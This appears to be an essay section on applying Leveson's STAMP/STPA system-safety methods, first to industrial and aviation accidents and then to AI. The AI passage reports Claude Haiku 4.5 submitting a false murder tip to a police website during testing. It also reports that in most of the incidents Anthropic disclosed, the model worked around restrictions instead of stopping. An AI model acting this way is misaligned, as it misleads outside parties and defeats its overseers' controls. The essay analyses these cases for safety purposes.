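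The operators had no training in starting up the plant, and they expected alarms and changes in pressure during a restart. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. The automated control system was set up for normal operation and was little help to them. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid they were heating, could not react with the catalyst in the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

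As the pressure rose, an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. Retraining the operators would not have corrected this design, and would have done little about the catalyst unless someone had first discovered the change.

Leveson credits the Dutch Safety Board's investigation of the explosion with looking well beyond the parts that failed. Her analysis of Moerdijk draws on the Board's report and identifies questions it left open, such as why the designers had not provided an emergency stop for the restart. Because her analysis relies on that report, it is not evidence that STAMP reveals causes other investigators miss.

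### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The largest official test so far comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a project with about 20 specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The specialists learned STPA in workshops and applied it to aircraft systems that regulators had already approved. They then compared their results with the original safety assessments and with real incidents they hadn't known about beforehand.

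One system was software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust while the aircraft is on the ground. The danger, as with the Mars Polar Lander, is that the software might register the aircraft as on the ground while it is flying. vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, list three flaws that could shut down both engines. One could do so without any failure if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual under certain conditions. Software of this kind had shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018, without causing an accident. After the 2018 incident, maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the causes exactly matched the flaws found with STPA.

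All the specialists who answered said that STPA offers a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about software. Sixty-nine per cent of the group said it would be more reliable than current practice at catching the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Six per cent said it would not, and 25 per cent did not answer. These percentages fit a group of 16, with 11 saying yes, one saying no and four not answering. Some of the specialists had missed part of the discussion of the crashes.

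The incidents are better evidence than the survey, which records the opinions of people who had just been taught the method. But the first author, John Thomas of MIT, helped develop STPA and wrote its handbook with Leveson. Rolls-Royce had also published an STPA study of a similar engine control system in 2014, so whoever chose the exercise may have known that there were flaws to find. No second group spent the same time re-examining the systems with an older method, so some of the improvement may have come from having new people look again.

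A comparison with HAZOP (hazard and operability study) by Faisal Jamal and colleagues (2022) came closer to a controlled test. Leveson calls it the most scientific comparison of the two methods. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant's design section by section and considers deviations such as "no flow". The comparison used equipment that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team had studied the equipment before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions, but missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve when another part of the plant tripped. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

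The STPA team did not know about the fire and worked only from information available before the plant started up. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well, but it identified the causes of the fire and the right corrections. Both teams found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP team was weaker at finding missing logic in the automation, conflicting commands and mistaken assumptions about operators.

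This is an impressive result, but the researchers used a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important, so STPA could not have done worse than HAZOP on that fire. A fairer test would apply both methods to many new plants and compare their findings with later incidents, including any that only HAZOP had anticipated. MIT's list of publications names Thomas as a co-author of both this study and a 2021 trial in which staff at the US nuclear regulator used STPA to find flaws that other teams had overlooked.

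Some evidence comes from outside the group that developed STPA, although Thomas and Van Houdt selected and summarised it. Researchers at Beihang University in China found that two older methods had missed causes of 20 serious incidents, and that STPA identified the gaps. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, used STPA alongside standard methods on a smoke control system and found more dangerous interactions. Rolls-Royce used STPA on an engine control system that had already passed its reviews and flown for two years, and found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour.

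Embraer and Rolls-Royce presented their results at workshops devoted to STAMP and STPA, where engineers who tried the method and found nothing new have little reason to speak. Leveson agrees that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP. Official interest is growing, and ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) includes guidance on STPA. But adoption doesn't prove that a method works, as the long popularity of Heinrich's percentages shows.

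Together, the studies give good evidence that STPA can reveal flaws that competent teams have missed, especially in software and in how people use it. They don't yet show how often STPA does this, or how often it misses flaws that an older method would find.

### Objections and replies

Leveson says that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once a team has experience. The fertiliser study supports this, but the hours a trained team spends on an analysis don't include the cost of training the team. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a facilitator, who typically has years of experience leading large STPA projects. Chahal and Mohammed, who work for the engineering firm Fluor, say that oil and gas companies already lack time and experts, and that regulators will need persuading. Such a company could well spend more on its first few STPA projects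 than it would using standard methods, even if later projects cost less.

The need for a skilled facilitator also makes unfavourable results hard to interpret. Leveson complains that published comparisons often compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners. The objection is reasonable for a particular study, but if every poor result can be blamed on the team, no result can count against STPA. Researchers could avoid this by agreeing on the teams' qualifications before seeing the findings. They would also need to test ordinary teams, since a method that works only for experts will prevent fewer accidents.

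Another objection is that STPA produces no probabilities, although a company with hundreds of scenarios and a limited budget has to decide which to deal with first. Leveson replies that risk should be judged by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints. Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo developed this idea in a 2021 MIT thesis, which ranks scenarios by how effective the measures against them are. This avoids inventing a failure rate for a design error. But suppose two scenarios are equally dangerous and equally poorly controlled, and one can arise on every landing while the other needs a storm that comes once in fifty years. The first is clearly more urgent, but recognizing that requires at least a rough estimate of frequency.

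The claim that STPA leads to fewer accidents is the hardest to support. In the abstract of her 2026 *Safety-III*, on the same MIT list, Leveson says that industries have used an approach based on systems theory to cut accident rates significantly, particularly in aviation. That approach is broader than STPA, and STPA itself accounts for little of aviation's safety record. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the FAA still has no guidance for companies that want to base a safety submission on STPA.

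Serious accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether STPA prevents them. Suppose two fleets would each be expected to have four accidents in a decade, and STPA reduces the expected number in one of them to two. If accidents occur independently, there is still a 27 per cent chance that the fleet using STPA will have at least as many accidents as the other. For now, researchers have to judge STPA mainly by whether analysts can use it to find flaws before the flaws cause harm.

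## Applying the critique to accidents with AI systems

### What Leveson has said about AI

Leveson has written very little about AI. Her 2011 book covers automation and software whose rules programmers write themselves. Her paper *Safety-III* (January 2026) discusses electronic health records, unstable military aircraft and drones, but not AI. The slides for her talk *Design and Assurance of Control Software* (2025), on designing software for dangerous machinery, don't mention AI either.

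Leveson's most direct statement about AI is one sentence in her 2026 article on loss prevention. She writes that operators used to run machinery directly by following set procedures, but now mostly supervise automated controllers, which takes more judgement and is harder to reduce to a procedure. She adds, without giving an example, that bringing AI into process control "will exacerbate all of these problems".

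Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, lists extending STPA to machine learning as a topic for new research, so she apparently doesn't consider the method complete for software that learns its behaviour from data. She and John Thomas have also asked how engineers could ensure that AI components meet their safety requirements, but they left the question open. In a 2023 paper on MIT's list of publications, Thomas and Ryan Bowers applied STPA to an aircraft flown by a neural network.

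Leveson's one prediction is therefore about the people who supervise AI, and it follows from her views on operators in general. Others have done most of the work of applying her ideas to the AI itself.

### Dobbe's seven lessons

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made the fullest early attempt. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the belief that enough data, technical fixes for fairness, ethical reflection and good documentation will make an AI system safe. He takes seven principles from Leveson and applies each to AI:

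| Leveson's principle | Dobbe's application to AI |
|---|---|
| Remove hazards instead of only making parts reliable | A model that performs well is not enough for safety, and is not always necessary |
| Look for missing constraints, not just events | Examine the managers and authorities around the AI |
| Do not rely on probabilities of failure | Assume the system will fail and plan how to prevent harm when it does |
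| Designers and operators understand a system differently | Expect users to misjudge what the AI can do |
| The flexibility of software is a danger | Treat AI models as a prime source of hazards |
| Safeguards weaken over time | Keep collecting feedback, especially under financial or political pressure |
| Organisations must be able to learn | Let people report problems safely, and act on the reports |

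Dobbe considers Leveson's "curse of flexibility" perhaps the most pressing problem for modern AI. With deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, developers don't write the detailed rules.

His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor and badly designed automation could explain the crashes, but the US House of Representatives also found competitive pressure, mistaken assumptions about pilots, concealment, conflicts of interest and too much influence by Boeing over its regulator. These findings are a good reason to look for causes beyond the aircraft. But engineers wrote the rules the plane's automation followed, so the example doesn't show whether Leveson's principles also work for software that learns.

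### Two attempts to use STPA on AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three systems that do learn from data:

- A Dutch program to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before they suspect it. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method.
- A Canadian program to adjust insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, without anyone approving each dose. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward.
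- Image generators that artists use to draft storyboards for videos.

Rismani talked to the developers of the two medical programs. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. She then drew three control structures for each system. The three for the sepsis program covered the preparation of the data, the building of the model and its use by doctors.

Several of the dangers she found would be hard to see by testing the model alone. The team preparing the sepsis data could include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The program would then seem to predict the illness while partly repeating what doctors thought, which would make it a poor early warning. The hospital's policy also matters, because an alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but the program is controlling the doctors if they must act on it. The people who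 built the image generators often had no way to send feedback to those who had assembled the training data.

Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA applies to AI with only a few adaptations, and they wrote a guideline for analysts without training in system safety. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence for STPA in aviation. Experts checked the findings, but the team didn't compare them with the results of another method or with later accidents. The most common unsafe control actions they found came from malfunctions, such as a pump that can't release enough insulin, and analysts using an older method would look for those too.

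They also ran into a difficulty that Leveson's examples don't have. Developers choose a model's data and structure but don't control what the model learns, and sometimes don't understand it.

None of the three systems was an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a series of actions on its own. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) came closer in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. For each part of a control loop, they asked which characteristics of AI could lead to a loss of control. The parts were the controller's decision-making, its process model, the process it controls, the sensors, the delays, and the devices that carry out commands. They turned the answers into prompts for people who run AI systems, and demonstrated the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

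They point out that an AI can be the controller in one loop and be controlled in another, and that a system can become dangerous even when every AI in it works exactly as trained. Their framework covers only a simple loop in normal operation. They don't fully deal with groups of agents or AI that changes its own training, and they don't try to address alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want. Their example shows how to use the prompts, but not whether an analyst would have missed the same dangers without them.

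The phrase "loss of control" also makes STAMP look like a closer fit than it is. In STAMP, it covers any case in which a system breaks a safety constraint, including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The International AI Safety Report, which Barrett and colleagues quote, uses it only for AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A method that works well for broken safety constraints in general may help little with that narrower problem.

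### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, while the company Anthropic was testing its language model Claude Haiku 4.5, the model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

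The reading that follows is an illustration of Leveson's approach, not an analysis by her or by Anthropic. The shortest account of the incident is that the model wrote a false tip and submitted it. Someone who stops there will want to retrain the model. A fuller account includes two more conditions, each with its own remedy:

| What contributed | Possible change | What the change would do |
|---|---|---|
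| The model submitted a false tip | Retrain the model | Make such submissions rarer, both in tests and in ordinary use |
| The test ran with live internet access | Cut off the access | Keep any model under test from reaching outside websites |
| Detecting and reporting the tip took two months | Monitor tests and warn outsiders sooner | Limit the harm and help prevent repeats |

In *Safety-III*, Leveson ranks eliminating a hazard as the best remedy, making it rarer as the next best, and limiting the damage afterwards as the least good, though the safest design often combines them. She gives the example of hospital tubing, where connectors that can't physically join the wrong tubes are safer than a policy telling staff to check. By this ranking, cutting off internet access was the right first step. Anthropic's decision to do so also means that it did not blame the incident on the model alone.

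But Leveson also says that eliminating a hazard can involve trade-offs, and here they could be considerable. Many users want a model to work on live websites, and a test without them may reveal less about what it will do there. The hazard would be gone from the tests but might return after release, so retraining still matters.

The short account doesn't fully explain the delay. Leveson says people can step in only if they learn in time that something is wrong and have some way to act on it. Retraining the model would fix neither of two possible causes. If Anthropic's staff had no timely sign of the submission, the tests needed better feedback. If somebody knew and waited to tell the police, the problem was a decision about reporting.

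In the DC-10 case, McDonnell Douglas blamed a baggage handler who worked for another organisation. But Anthropic both made the model and ran the tests, so blaming the model would not have moved responsibility outside the company. It could still have drawn attention away from the staff who run the tests and towards those who train models.

### How far a model resembles a worker

Blaming a worker for an accident can be unfair, and it leaves unsafe conditions in place. Nobody loses a job when a model is blamed, so only the second objection matters here. That objection is weaker for a model than for a worker, because the developer produced the model's behaviour through training and can change it through more training, which is a change of design. Tracing an accident to the model is therefore more like tracing the DC-10 crash to the cargo door than to the man who closed it.

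However, retraining a model is less predictable than redesigning a door latch, whose workings an engineer can usually explain. The developer has to test the retrained model to find out what else has changed. Leveson notes that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings, as with the change of catalyst at Moerdijk. A retrained model may need a new hazard analysis for the same reason.

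Often only the developer can retrain the model, so a hospital that buys a sepsis program may have to accept the model as it is. The hospital can still decide how doctors see the alerts, whether they must act on them and what else they can check. The doctor is the closest counterpart to Heinrich's worker. An investigator can blame her for following a false alert without checking it, or for ignoring a correct one. Leveson's argument about hindsight applies to her without adaptation.

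Leveson's idea of an accident in which every part meets its specification is harder to apply. Her 2024 slides include a case that fits it well. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot, as a planned test, aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fired. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Someone had deliberately designed that substitution, and an analyst could have found it by reading the requirements.

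A trained model has no such complete list of rules to read. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026), who leads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, objects that the classical safety standards assume engineers fully specify behaviour at design time. The National Academies, in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, give the example of a self-driving car that misperceives a pedestrian and hits her. Engineers can require the car not to hit pedestrians, but they can't describe every image that contains a pedestrian.

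Developers can set a statistical requirement for a model. Suppose it must recognise 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians in a test, and it does. If it later misses a pedestrian and the car hits her, the model met its requirement but still made the mistake that caused the accident. Whether it "failed" depends on whether the investigator looks at the single mistake or the overall rate.

Safety constraints avoid much of this difficulty because they can apply to the whole system. "No test may send anything to a real police website" is clear whatever the model has learned, and engineers can check whether the network enforces it. STAMP therefore applies to AI better than the idea of a component interaction accident does.

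Some cases are less ambiguous than the pedestrian case. Anthropic reported that in most of the incidents it disclosed, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Working around a restriction is closer to what Heinrich called an unsafe act than to the lander's software following its instructions. An investigator who followed Leveson would still ask whether the model could have finished its task within the restriction, and whether its training had rewarded finishing regardless. A worker who bypasses an interlock because there is no other way to clear a jam is in a similar position.

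### Whether to start with the model or the system around it

Developers put copies of one model into many products, which is a strong reason to study the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act across situations. A tendency to work around restrictions would go into every product, and each company using the model would have to guard against it separately. The guards would also have to cover a very wide range of actions. Analysts can list the commands a lander's software can give, but an agent with a web browser can send almost any text to almost any site. Whether the model tends to avoid harmful actions matters a great deal when nobody can anticipate them all.

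The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a prominent advocate of changing the AI itself. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which he and his co-authors recommend training it differently. They also quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources of loss of control.

The same pattern appeared on several websites in Anthropic's incidents, which gives some support to the view that the model was at fault. But Claude had access to live websites in every incident, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the fault was in the model or in how the company gave it access.

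The argument for starting with the surrounding system is that people can know very little about what a model has learned. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of a critical part's behaviour to rely on it, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can understand. Negri is taking a similar approach with warehouse robots by developing a safety supervisor that operates while the robot is running.

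Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing alone is not enough, and a calculation supports them. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something dangerous on each task, independently of the others. It has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without an incident. If users then give it a million tasks, they should expect about 100 incidents.

Simple guards also have limits. A device that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guards may need machine learning, and look for ways to reduce the trust placed in them.

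David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, argued more generally for outside safeguards in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that he wants the industry to copy the layers of protection in aviation and nuclear power. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

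Leveson would probably welcome the planning more than the redundancy. In her 2026 article, she lists overreliance on redundancy among the deeper causes of accidents. Layers of AI monitoring that use copies of the same model could share a weakness, as duplicate computers on the Mars Polar Lander would have done.

In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee credits decades of safety engineering with some of the most dependable systems ever built. It also finds that using machine learning in safety-critical systems requires new standards, regulations and testing methods. *The Safety of Autonomy* similarly argues that existing safety processes remain valid but need additional methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

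STAMP can account for a model's dispositions, because it can treat an AI as something controlled as well as a controller. During training, the developers are the controllers and their tests provide the feedback. A harmful tendency that survives training is then evidence of inadequate control during development, and studying it is part of studying the system. But describing training as a control loop doesn't show how to detect or remove the tendency. An analyst who uses STPA on an AI agent still needs evidence about the model from people who study models directly.
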